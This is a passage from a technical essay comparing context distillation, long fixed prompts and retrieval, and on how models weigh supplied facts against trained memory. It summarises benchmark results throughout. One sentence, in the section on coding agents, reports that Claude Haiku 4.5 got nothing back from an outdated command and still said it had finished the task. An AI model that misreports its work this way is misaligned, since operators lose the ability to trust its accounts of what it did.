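These experiments used system prompts with instructions, hints for games and advice on solving math problems, and Wang and colleagues trained each model only once. The problem may be smaller with factual documents. In Kujanpää and colleagues' results, adding retrieved documents to a distilled model helped on four of the five tests. Charakorn and colleagues also saw slight gains on two sets of long documents when they gave the model the text again. A developer should therefore test a distilled model both with and without its text, but needn't assume the text will do harm.

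### When the text changes

A document that corrects what the model learned is a harder test than one that repeats it, because the model has to follow the text over its training. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* measured how distillation affects a model's ability to do this. The team used on-policy distillation from a larger teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about research papers. They then made two versions of each test paper, one with the crucial fact edited to support a different answer and one with the evidence deleted.

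| | Before training | After distillation | After paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Kept the old answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Abstained when the evidence was gone | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Claims that the paper supported | 69.8% | 57.0% | 65.4% |

The third row counts only questions that the model answered correctly on the original paper. Distillation made the model more accurate on the original papers but worse at following an edit, so a developer who looked only at the first row would have seen only the improvement.

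Old answers increased most on questions where the model had already favored the old answer before distillation, without being shown a paper. The increase was about 20 points for the quarter of questions with the strongest such preference and 5 points for the quarter with the weakest.

Context distillation deliberately gives the model a strong bias toward the facts in the text, which is the main reason to worry about corrections. Suppose the shop distills a 30-day returns policy and later cuts the limit to 14 days. Even if the operator adds the new policy to the system prompt or a search finds it, the model may still tell customers they have 30 days. The error would be consistent, and the model might cite the new policy while making it.

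That prediction is an inference, because the student in the experiment had the paper in its prompt throughout training, and nobody removed a text that the model had learned. Those conditions should, if anything, have trained the student to use the paper in its prompt. A student that has practiced only without the text should be even less likely to follow it.

The paired training in the last column gave the student two versions of each paper with different answers, and rewarded it for preferring the answer that each version supported. Distillation had lowered accuracy on edited papers, and the paired training recovered about two-thirds of that loss. A shop could try something similar by distilling the 30-day policy while also training the model to follow an altered policy whenever one is in the prompt.

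The remedy from Wang and colleagues could have the opposite effect. It teaches the model to give the same answers with the text as without it, which the operator wants when the text repeats what the model knows, but not when the text corrects the model. In one of their games, where hints still helped the distilled model, the remedy reduced its win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%.

### What the operator saves and gives up

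Removing the text from the prompt reduces the computation and memory needed for each answer. In tests by Yan and colleagues, it cut prompts from as many as 23,500 tokens to about 100. For the longest documents, keeping the text in the prompt took 5.8 times as much peak memory as removing it. For a single 128,000-token document, Charakorn and colleagues cut the extra memory from more than 12 gigabytes to less than 50 megabytes.

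Training saves less when the background text is short, especially now that prompt caching is cheap. The 50 facts in the Cortex experiment came to 809 tokens. At Anthropic's current price for reusing cached text with Claude Opus 5.5, keeping them in the prompt would cost about a sixtieth of a cent per question, so training them into the weights would have to be very cheap to compete. A company that rents its model also usually can't change the weights or see the full set of probabilities that distillation uses.

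Facts also become harder to edit. To change the Sunday hours, the developer has to repeat the distillation or add an update that overrides the old fact, then check that the model's other answers haven't changed. If every document has its own adapter, replacing one takes about half a minute on the eight-GPU machine that Yan and colleagues used, though adapters for their longest conversations took almost 14 minutes.

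Training the background into the weights also leaves the model without a source text to quote. When the returns policy is in the prompt, the model can quote the sentence that excludes clearance items, and software can check that the quotation appears in the policy. If the policy is only in the weights, the model has to quote from memory, and the quotation may be wrong in the same way as the answer. The operator can search for a supporting passage afterwards, but then has to maintain a search system as well as the trained model.

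Finally, nobody can read an adapter to find out what background the model was given, so outsiders lose the record that a published prompt provides. An operator can keep the original text on file, but it shows only what was in the teacher's prompt. Somebody has to test the student with questions to find out which of those facts it learned.

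## Missed passages, long prompts and reworded questions

A search can fail to find the passage that answers a question. A long fixed text can contain the passage, and the model can still overlook it. To compare these failures, it helps to split the chance of a well-supported answer into three parts:

P(answer rests on the right passage) = coverage × P(found) × P(used)

Coverage is the share of questions whose answer is in the fixed text or the searchable collection. P(found) is the chance that a passage in the collection reaches the prompt, which is 1 for a fixed text. P(used) is the chance that the model reads the passage correctly once it is there. The formula does not account for whether the passage is still true.

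Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's fixed text covers 90% of customers' questions, but the model uses the right sentence only 85% of the time because the text is long. The shop's searchable collection is larger and covers 98% of questions. The search finds the right passage 85% of the time, and the model uses that passage 95% of the time because it has little else to read.

- Fixed text: 0.90 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.77
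- Retrieval: 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.79

Retrieval comes out slightly ahead, but modest changes reverse the order:

| Change | Fixed text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| The search finds the passage 80% of the time | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The model uses the fixed text 90% of the time | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The fixed text covers 98% of questions | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| The search finds the passage 95% of the time | 0.77 | 0.88 |

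The fourth row is optimistic, because a text that covers more is also longer, and the model may use it less well.

If both methods work from the same documents, coverage doesn't affect the comparison. Fixed text then does better whenever the chance that the model uses the relevant passage in a long prompt is higher than the chance that the search finds the passage and the model then uses it. Most experiments compare the methods this way, which removes retrieval's main advantage, that it can cover more than fits in a prompt. The experiments below also vary only the text given to the model when it answers, not the text it is trained on.

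### Three machine manuals

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested both methods on manuals for factory machines. Their 162 questions covered a manual mill (51), a computer-controlled lathe (51) and a robot arm that works next to people (60). Engineers and safety experts had checked the reference answers. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered each question once with the text of all three manuals in the prompt, once with passages found by a search by meaning, and once with passages found by a keyword search. GPT-5 Pro judged the 972 answers.

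| | All manuals | Search by meaning | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| Correct, GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Input tokens per question | 247,754 | 8,399 | 8,569 |
| Average cost per question | 11.8 cents | 0.45 cents | 0.46 cents |

Across the two models, loading all the manuals gave 73.1% correct answers and search by meaning gave 65.4%. The methods disagreed on 79 of the 324 matched pairs of answers. Loading the manuals was correct in 52 of those and search in 27, a split that would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.005). The evidence is a little weaker than this p-value implies, because the test treats the two models' answers to the same question as unrelated. Even so, the cheaper model with all the manuals answered more questions correctly than the better model with search.

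These scores count wrong answers, not hallucinations. Hamilton and colleagues found cases in which a system correctly replied that the documents didn't contain the answer, but the judge marked it wrong because the reference answer assumed information from elsewhere. They argue that this affects all the methods equally. But a model has more reason to refuse when a search has missed the passage, so refusals could account for part of the 7.7-point gap. A worker who asks how to stop the robot is much safer with "I can't find this in the manual" than with the wrong procedure, but the score counts both as wrong.

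In the study, the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question as search by meaning, without caching. At the mini model's list price of $0.75 per million tokens, 247,754 tokens cost 18.6 cents, almost exactly the average cost the study reports for that model. The manuals were the same for every question, so an operator who put them first in the prompt could cache them. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the full manuals would cost a little under three times as much as search.

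The price of each additional correct answer is more useful to an operator than the ratio. Without caching, including the full manuals cost about $1.47 for each correct answer beyond those achieved with search by meaning. With caching, this falls to about 10 cents. Either amount seems small compared with the cost of an injury, but the small manufacturers the study was meant for may ask too few questions to keep the cache from expiring.

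More capable models make both methods more expensive but leave the ratio of their costs about the same. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* price page lists OpenAI's model at $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million cached ones. At those prices, the cached manuals would cost about 25 cents per question and the uncached retrieved passages about 8 cents.

The long prompt had a median response time of 2.8 seconds, compared with 4.0 for search by meaning and 3.6 for keyword search, though the differences between the averages could be due to chance.

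### Finding one fact and finding all of them

A wrong answer about a lathe could come from a bad search or bad reading, and a correctness score doesn't show which. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, separated the two by requiring models to cite the numbered lines that supported each answer. They also measured how often the search returned those lines.

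One of their collections has 609 news articles, with questions that need two to four facts from different articles. When the search returned ten passages, they included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. Simple probability would suggest a gap this wide. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each of three facts, it will find at least one 88% of the time and all three 13% of the time. A search that looks reliable on single facts can therefore be poor at comparisons, which need several.

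Three models then answered 50 of these questions, and all did much better with long prompts than with ten retrieved passages. GPT-5 scored 86% with the long prompt and 60% with retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% and 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78% and 44%. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, the comparison is unfair to retrieval. The long prompt always contained every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others, while the search had to cover all 609. Choosing the articles this way set P(found) in the formula to 1 for the long prompt, which an operator with a large collection can't do.

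GPT-5's 60% accuracy is also far above the 19% of questions for which the search found all the evidence. The model must often have answered correctly from part of the evidence, by inference, from memory or by luck. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this.

Their fairer test gave both methods the same 11 research papers. Each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title. Five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with all the papers in the prompt, and between 0.51 and 0.57 with the better of two retrieval formats. Only 38 questions were answerable, so the long prompt's lead of 0.05 with GPT-5 amounts to about two questions. But the long prompt scored higher with all five models, and with three open models on a larger set of 200 questions.

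The search performed poorly partly because a paragraph from the middle of a paper doesn't show who wrote it, just as the passage in Anthropic's example doesn't name the company. Putting the title, abstract and section headings back around the retrieved paragraphs helped four of the five models. The retrieval formats in this comparison supplied only three paragraphs, so retrieving more might have closed some of the gap.

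With retrieval, the models declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. Much of the damage from failed searches was therefore refusals rather than false statements. This makes it more likely that refusals also contributed to the gap in the manufacturing study.

The paper's title blames retrieval, which fits the strongest models better than the others. In one test, the answer depended on two facts in a long text. GPT-5 cited the main fact 95% of the time and the supporting one 99% of the time, while GPT-4o cited them 71% and 21% of the time. With a weaker model, overlooking facts in the supplied text can cause as many errors as failed searches.

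Asking for citations may help with that. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models was 9 to 19 percentage points higher when they also had to cite lines. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not improve. The instruction adds only a sentence to the system prompt, so it is worth trying with any long fixed text.

### How accuracy changes with length

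The manuals came to about 250,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 77 English and 26 Chinese novels of up to a million tokens. They had a model write 11,584 questions with the help of online plot summaries, then kept the 1,124 that passed checks for accuracy and realism and that none of four strong models could answer from memory. Without the books, no model scored above 11.7%, so the results mostly reflect what the models got from the text.

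The team compared three methods. A simple search supplied the three best-matching passages of 512 tokens each. An agent could search the same way up to eight times, changing its query between searches. The long-context method put the entire book in the prompt. For each model, the table shows the percentage of correct answers on books that fit in its prompt, so the rows cover different sets of books.

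| | One search | Repeated search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| o4-mini | 57.1 | 64.1 | 49.5 |
| Average of all 14 configurations | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 |

Loading the whole book gave the best average results, but it came first in only seven of the 14 configurations. Repeated search came first in six and a single search in one. The choice of model mattered more than the averages suggest. For example, an operator who switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o4-mini to save money would have done better to switch from loading the book to searching it too.

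With a single search, all the models scored between 43.5% and 52.3% on the full set of questions. Du and colleagues take this narrow range as a sign that the search limited the scores, since even a better model can't use a passage it doesn't have. Repeated search supports their view, because it let at least one model answer 72.6% of the questions that none could answer after one search. The single search also supplied only three short passages, so it is a weak stand-in for a good modern retrieval system.

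Repeated search depends on the model recognizing that it doesn't know the answer yet. Du and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. Suppose that after each search the model gives the right answer with probability a, gives a wrong answer with probability e, and otherwise searches again. With no limit on searches,

accuracy = a / (a + e)

If a is 0.3 and e is 0.1, the model ends up right 75% of the time. If e is 0.3, it is right only 50% of the time, because it stops at a wrong answer more often. With a single search, accuracy is 30% in both cases. An overconfident agent therefore misses correct answers it would otherwise have reached.

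All three methods were less accurate on longer books. Average accuracy was lower on the full set than on books of up to 128,000 tokens, by 6.8 points for a single search, 5.5 for repeated search and 6.3 for putting the whole book in the prompt. The full set includes the shorter books, so the drop on the longest ones must be larger. The decline was about as large for search as for the whole book, although people often cite this kind of decline as an argument against long prompts. A longer book has more passages that resemble the right one, so the right one is more likely to be missing from the few that a search returns.

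Some of the loss with whole books came from formatting errors rather than factual ones. When the prompt was very long, models such as o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often failed to follow the simple instruction to put their answers in the required format. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the format and maintained its accuracy at every length.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models now read long prompts much more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports results on a test in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight very similar requests hidden in a long conversation. The test penalizes a model that finds roughly the right place but picks the wrong item.

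| Length of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Willison commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges. The result means that the best available model would probably not overlook a plainly stated fact in a shop's 300,000 tokens of product manuals. P(used) would be close to 1, and the main remaining reasons to use retrieval would be cost, coverage and the size of the collection.

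The test doesn't cover every kind of reading error. The model has to find and copy a reply, but it doesn't have to combine a warning on page 40 with a setting on page 900. Many operators will also choose cheaper models for customer service, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that accuracy can drop quickly even in a model that was recently at the frontier.

### Fixed files and on-demand documentation for coding agents

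Coding agents, which are models that read, write and run software, allow a more direct comparison between fixed context and looking things up. Many software projects have a file called AGENTS.md that describes the project and its conventions and is always included in the agent's prompt. The alternative is to keep documentation in separate files that the agent opens when it decides it needs them. One common format is a skill, a package of instructions and reference material with a short description that is always in the prompt.

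Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested both in January 2026. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes coding tasks that used Next.js 16 features too new to be in the models' training data.

| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill | 53% |
| A skill, with instructions to use it | 79% |
| An index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The skill made no difference on its own because the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. For on-demand documentation, P(found) is the chance that the agent looks multiplied by the chance that it then finds the right page. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent also often failed to look, searching for only about half of the general claims it had to check.

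Telling the agent to use the skill raised its use to over 95%, but the results then depended on how the instruction was worded. When told to open the skill first, the agent sometimes followed the documentation and overlooked the project's own settings. It did better when it explored the project first.

The winning setup combined fixed background with retrieval. The fixed file was an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation, and the agent still had to open the pages. The file also included an instruction to rely on the documentation over memory, which may account for some of the improvement. The test was probably small, since the pass rates in Vercel's post are consistent with 19 tasks. If there were 19, the last improvement, from 79% to 100%, amounted to four tasks. Vercel has nonetheless acted on the result. According to the Next.js notes on version 16.3, new projects come with the documentation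 bundled and a pointer to it in AGENTS.md, and the developers have retired their separate tools for looking it up.

A fixed index can cover a very large collection. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library with almost 3 million tokens of documentation, whose names and descriptions take up 14,246 tokens in the system prompt, or 0.48% of the total. But the agent has to choose from those descriptions alone, at a median of 67 tokens per skill. If a description doesn't mention what the agent needs, the agent has no reason to open the file. Loading every skill in full isn't a safe alternative. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, got worse at picking the right skill as the number of fully loaded skills grew.

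Two other studies found that fixed files made almost no difference. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. These developer-written files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Model-written files lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by 20% to 23%. The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used a tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of how the project was organized didn't help them find the right code any sooner.

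Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared agents given no file, a fixed file or on-demand pages. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file, 56% with the fixed file and 56% with on-demand pages. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 59%, 57% and 53%. The study had only 17 tasks, too few to rule out a useful difference. Khatri calculated that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. For two of the three projects, the on-demand pages also contained 10 to 18 times as much text as the fixed file, so the comparison changed the content as well as the method.

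In Khatri's review of the failures, the agents that came close to passing had usually made a design or coding mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. The file did help efficiency in one project, where it warned that running all the tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt, compared with 2.4 times with the fixed file and 1.7 with the on-demand pages.

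These results are compatible if supplied text helps mainly when it contains something the model can't get otherwise. Vercel chose features the models had never encountered. The other two studies used ordinary tasks in a common programming language, and the agents could read the project's code. *Agent-Diff* (2026) found the same pattern within one experiment. Documentation for the file-storage service Box helped most with features released after most of the models' training data ended. Without the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature, got nothing back and reported that it had finished the task.

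Documentation is most clearly needed when a model would otherwise make things up. In *ClawsBench* (2026), agents that had no documentation for unfamiliar office software produced over a thousand errors by inventing commands. Either a fixed file or a page opened on demand could supply the real commands. Similarly, a shop's system prompt should contain its returns policy and opening hours, which no model could supply on its own, but needn't include common knowledge such as what a kettle is.

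### What happens when a customer rewords the question

All the scores so far measure how often a model is right, not whether it gives the same answer each time. Supporters of a fixed text point out that when a customer rewords a question, a search may return different passages and lead to a different answer.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured this kind of inconsistency on multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different versions of a prompt produce different answers to the same question. For a single question x, they define

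self-consistency(x) = P(two randomly chosen versions of the prompt get the same answer)

and treat the model as consistent on that question if the value is at least 0.8. If nine of ten versions get one answer and the tenth gets another, the question just passes. If the split is eight to two, it fails.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable even when its answers to individual questions change. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on a set of medical questions regardless of the order of the answer options, with a standard deviation of less than half a point. But its choice changed with the order on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its choice on only 31%. Llama 2 was largely guessing, while Llama 3 more often gave the same wrong answer every time.

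Ganesh and colleagues then added retrieval from Wikipedia on two of the tests and reworded the questions. They sorted the questions into consistently right, consistently wrong, and random, where the answer depended on the wording. Retrieval moved many questions into the consistently right group, so errors became less frequent. Among the remaining errors, more questions moved from consistently wrong to random than the other way. Rewording changed the retrieved documents most often for questions in the random group.

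Retrieval thus made the models more accurate overall but made a larger share of their errors unpredictable. Unpredictable errors can be harder for people to notice but easier for software to catch. If a chatbot gives every customer the wrong returns deadline, the owner will probably hear about it and can correct the text. If it gives the wrong deadline only to customers who write "clearance" instead of "sale", the owner may test it, get the right answer and never find the problem. Software can catch such errors by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers, but this doesn't work for errors that are the same every time.

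The experiment probably overstates the problem for current systems. It used keyword search, which depends on exact wording, and search by meaning should be less sensitive to rewording. The models were small and mostly several years old. A program reworded the questions, and nobody checked that every new version still meant the same thing.

It also had no fixed-text condition. Keeping the evidence the same removes one cause of inconsistency, but others remain, since the models in the medical results changed their answers even without retrieval. Greater consistency than retrieval is one of the more plausible advantages of a fixed text, but none of these studies measured the difference.

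### Removing the fixed text and the search in turn

An older experiment combined a fixed text with retrieval, then removed each to measure its contribution. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions as characters from films and plays. Their method, RoleFact, put a fixed profile of the character in the prompt along with scenes retrieved for the question. It then checked each claim in the draft answer and removed those with too little support.

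Many of the questions were traps, such as one that asked Anakin from *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock, a *Star Trek* character, had influenced him. The fact score in the table is the share of claims that the story supports.

| | Fact score | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and retrieved scenes | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| Without the profile | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| Without the retrieved scenes | 0.58 | 3.2 |

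Removing the scenes lowered the fact score more than removing the profile did. Based on these averages, an answer contained roughly 1.4 unsupported claims with both sources, 1.6 without the profile and 2.3 without the scenes, so the scenes did more to prevent false claims. The profile did more to give the character something true to say, since removing it reduced the number of supported claims more.

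The comparison isn't entirely even, because RoleFact also used the scenes to check the draft, so removing them may have weakened the checking as well as the writing. The model is also long out of date. But each source added something the other didn't replace, which gives some support to combining a fixed core with search for the rest, a design Chan and colleagues suggested but didn't test.

### What would settle the dispute

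Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes the recent literature on long prompts and retrieval as contradictory. It cites a study in which agents that navigated a collection by its structure beat plain search on a single, well-organized subject but not on a pool of unrelated facts, so a result from one kind of collection may not apply to another.

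A better experiment would give the same model each question with three prompts: the whole collection, the results of a good search, and only the passages that contain the answer. The third prompt would show how well the model does with a perfect search. Comparing its score with the whole collection's would show how much length lowers the score, and comparing it with the real search's would show how much missed or distracting passages do.

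*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) uses part of this design. It shortens long prompts by removing irrelevant text while keeping the evidence, and tests the same questions at each length. Cutting off the end of a prompt instead could remove the answer, and the experimenter might mistake the effect of lost evidence for an effect of length.

Three additions would make the experiment useful to someone choosing between the methods. First, the experimenters should collect questions from real users before choosing the fixed text, so that the results include questions the text doesn't cover. In Chan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, by contrast, the loaded text always contained the answer. Second, they should ask each question in several wordings and compare the answers. Third, the graders should count false statements and refusals separately.

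The experiment would also have to be large. In the manufacturing study, the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of the matched pairs. At that rate, about 300 questions would be enough to detect an eight-point difference with 80% probability, but a three-point difference would take about 2,000. Detecting the two-and-a-half-point difference in the invented example at the start of this section would take about 3,000.

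## Does the model believe the text it is given?

A model can find the right sentence in its prompt and still answer from what it learned in training. For example, the line in Anthropic's system prompt that named the US president helped only if the model followed it instead of what it had learned. But following the prompt can also cause errors, because some supplied facts are wrong or out of date.

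The balance depends on how reliable the text is. Take only the questions where the text and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right. If the text is right in a share s of these conflicts, then

accuracy = s × (share of true texts followed) + (1 − s) × (share of false texts rejected)

Suppose the model can't tell true texts from false ones. If a shop's text is right in 95% of conflicts, a model that follows it 30% of the time answers 32% of these questions correctly, and a model that follows it 95% of the time answers about 90% correctly. If the text comes from a poor collection and is right in only 40% of conflicts, the model that follows it less often does better, with 54% correct compared with 41%.

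### One sentence against a coherent passage

The wording of a false fact can matter more than whether the developer trained the model to resist it. The September 2026 study *Rewired or Gated?* tested three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. It compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

The team gave the models 764 false claims (870 for Gemma), mostly about which sport an athlete plays, with the rest about official languages, company headquarters and capitals. Each claim came in two forms. The short form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The long form was a coherent passage that supported the claim with invented details, such as Messi joining the NBA through the draft and being famous for his play on the court. The table shows how often each model gave the false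 answer.

| | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models far less likely to accept a false claim when it was given as a sentence on its own, consistent with the drop in context reliance that Goyal and colleagues saw during fine-tuning. But this resistance almost disappeared when the same claim appeared in a passage.

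Besides adding invented support, the passages repeated the false answer three to five times and included a question just before the unfinished sentence that ended both kinds of prompt. The repetition and the question could both matter. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that simply stating a false capital twice made every size of Pythia, an older family of base models, follow it at least 85% of the time. It also found that Qwen3 14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

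Still, other work supports the main result. When Fouilhé and colleagues presented a false fact in a coherent passage instead of a single sentence, all 31 of their models followed it more often, by a median of 19 points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reconciles two older results that seem to conflict by considering the quality of the evidence. In a 2021 study, models answered from memory 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in a passage. In a 2024 study, models followed fluent counterevidence 96% of the time.

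The effect of tuning is less consistent across models. Across six kinds of fact, Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning made Ministral 3 Instruct models give the remembered answer 21 points more often, but made Qwen3 models give it 13 points less often. A developer therefore can't assume that a tuned model will reject a bare statement, whether the statement is true or false.

### The attention heads behind the choice

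At every layer, a model runs the attention calculation described earlier several times in parallel, with different learned numbers each time. Each of these parallel calculations is an attention head. Some heads, called context heads, mainly raise the score of the answer in the prompt. Others, called memory heads, mainly raise the score of the answer stored in the weights. Many do some of both, so *Rewired or Gated?* places each head on a scale:

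role = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|)

Here c is how much the head favors the supplied answer and m is how much it favors the remembered one. The role is +1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head.

To check that these heads affect the answer, the team switched off the five most important context heads in each model by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes whatever the head had taken from the prompt. In the base models, the rate of following the false facts fell by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma, and Gemma then followed only about 4% of them. Switching off five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average. Switching off the top five memory heads raised the rate by 4 to 25 points across the base and tuned models.

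Tuning changed few of these heads. Eight or nine of the ten most important context heads were the same before and after, and only two or three heads in each family changed roles. The tuned models' extra skepticism therefore seems to come from changes in how strongly existing heads act. In principle, a developer could strengthen the context heads to make a tuned model accept short factual statements, but the model would then accept false ones too. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite earlier work in which heads switched roles after slight changes to the conflict.

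### Why a line in a system prompt may be doubted

System prompts often state facts in short lines, while a search usually returns whole paragraphs. The results for small models suggest that a tuned model could discount a short line in its system prompt but accept a retrieved passage, whether or not either is true. This is an inference, because the experiment used no system prompt or chat format and supplied only false statements. But *Rewired or Gated?* warns that tuned models may give too little weight to true facts stated briefly.

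The concern applies only when the model already has its own answer. A model has no prior belief about a small shop's opening hours, so one line should be enough. *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions* (Addlesee, 2024), an early test of facts supplied in the prompt, used healthcare and finance information that the models could not have seen in training. One version of the instructions, the "Jodie" prompt, improved accuracy by up to 28%, and by 12% on average. The wording around the facts can therefore matter even when the facts are new to the model.

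The wording of the fact itself also affects whether a model believes it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,462 false facts, each worded in 19 ways. Across 16 models, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were unusually persuasive, as were formal language and appeals to authority. Hedged statements and reports of what somebody believes were less persuasive than average. Adding a word such as "definitely" made no reliable difference. An operator could use these findings to write more convincing system prompts, but this would also make any errors in them more convincing.

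Much larger models also respond to how well supported a claim seems. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer. The models followed false claims more often when the prompt attributed them to a credible source than when the user asserted them. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better.

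In one test, half of the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and half were false. When the source was described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the claims and Opus 5 adopted 27%. Sonnet 5 accepted too much, since it must have adopted at least 96% of the false claims. Opus 5 adopted at most 54% of the corrections, so it rejected too much, but a single score for resisting falsehoods would have missed that and made it look better than Sonnet 5.

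Telling a model to be skeptical doesn't solve this. Shapira and colleagues added system prompts that warned against deferring to the user but didn't mention other sources. The models followed users less often, but also followed trustworthy sources less often, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87).

### Testing true but surprising facts

A direct test of the inference about system prompts would use true facts that contradict what the model learned, such as a company's change of chief executive after the knowledge cutoff. The experimenters would first ask each question without any text and keep only those where the model consistently gives the old answer. They would then pair each true update with an equally plausible false one and write each as both a single sentence and a passage. They would test each text both in the system message and among retrieved passages, at the same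 distance from the question, which gives eight versions of each question.

The main result would be how much more often the model follows true updates than false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it follows 30% of the true sentences and 25% of the false ones, but 95% of the true passages and 92% of the false ones. The passages would make the model follow more updates without making it better at telling true from false. An operator with reliable facts should still use passages, because most of what the model accepted would be true.

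*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar experiment that would also include questions with insufficient evidence. It recommends varying the source's authority separately from the persuasiveness of the writing, because otherwise a model that responds only to confident prose could seem to be judging sources. *MemToC* (2026) already uses part of this design, comparing correct and incorrect tool results with the answer the model gives on its own.

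### Does the system message carry special weight?

Developers train models to prioritize instructions in the system message, so an operator might expect facts there to carry more weight too. But comparisons of system and user messages can easily mislead, because moving text from one message to the other usually also changes its position in the prompt.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the two by testing Qwen3.5-27B on 300 multiple-choice questions that it almost never got wrong on its own. A note in the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct, either as a bare claim or with a persuasive false argument. The table shows the approximate error rates with the note in each of three places.

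| | End of system message | Start of user message | After the answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 11% | 14% | 22% |
| Claim with a false argument | 61% | 67% | 40% |

The first two places both come just before the question, so the small difference between them is due to the message type. The note was 3 to 6 points less persuasive in the system message. Moving it within the user message had a larger effect, but the direction depended on the type of note. A bare claim did more harm just before the model answered, while an argument did more harm before the question.

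These results also support the inference about terse facts, this time in a larger tuned model with a real system message. A false claim with an argument caused more than five times as many errors as the claim alone in the same position. But advice on an exam question differs from background knowledge, and models vary widely. Ni cites a test in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

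Studies of instructions don't show a consistent advantage for the system prompt either. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to 160 writing rules, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model. It reduced compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

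*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) studied contradictory instructions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss followed an operator's instruction about 88% of the time when it came last in a developer message, compared with 54% to 63% when the same labeled text was in a user message. Qwen 3 depended more on the order of the instructions. A model can therefore give more weight to instructions in one kind of message, but whether it does the same for facts needs a separate test.

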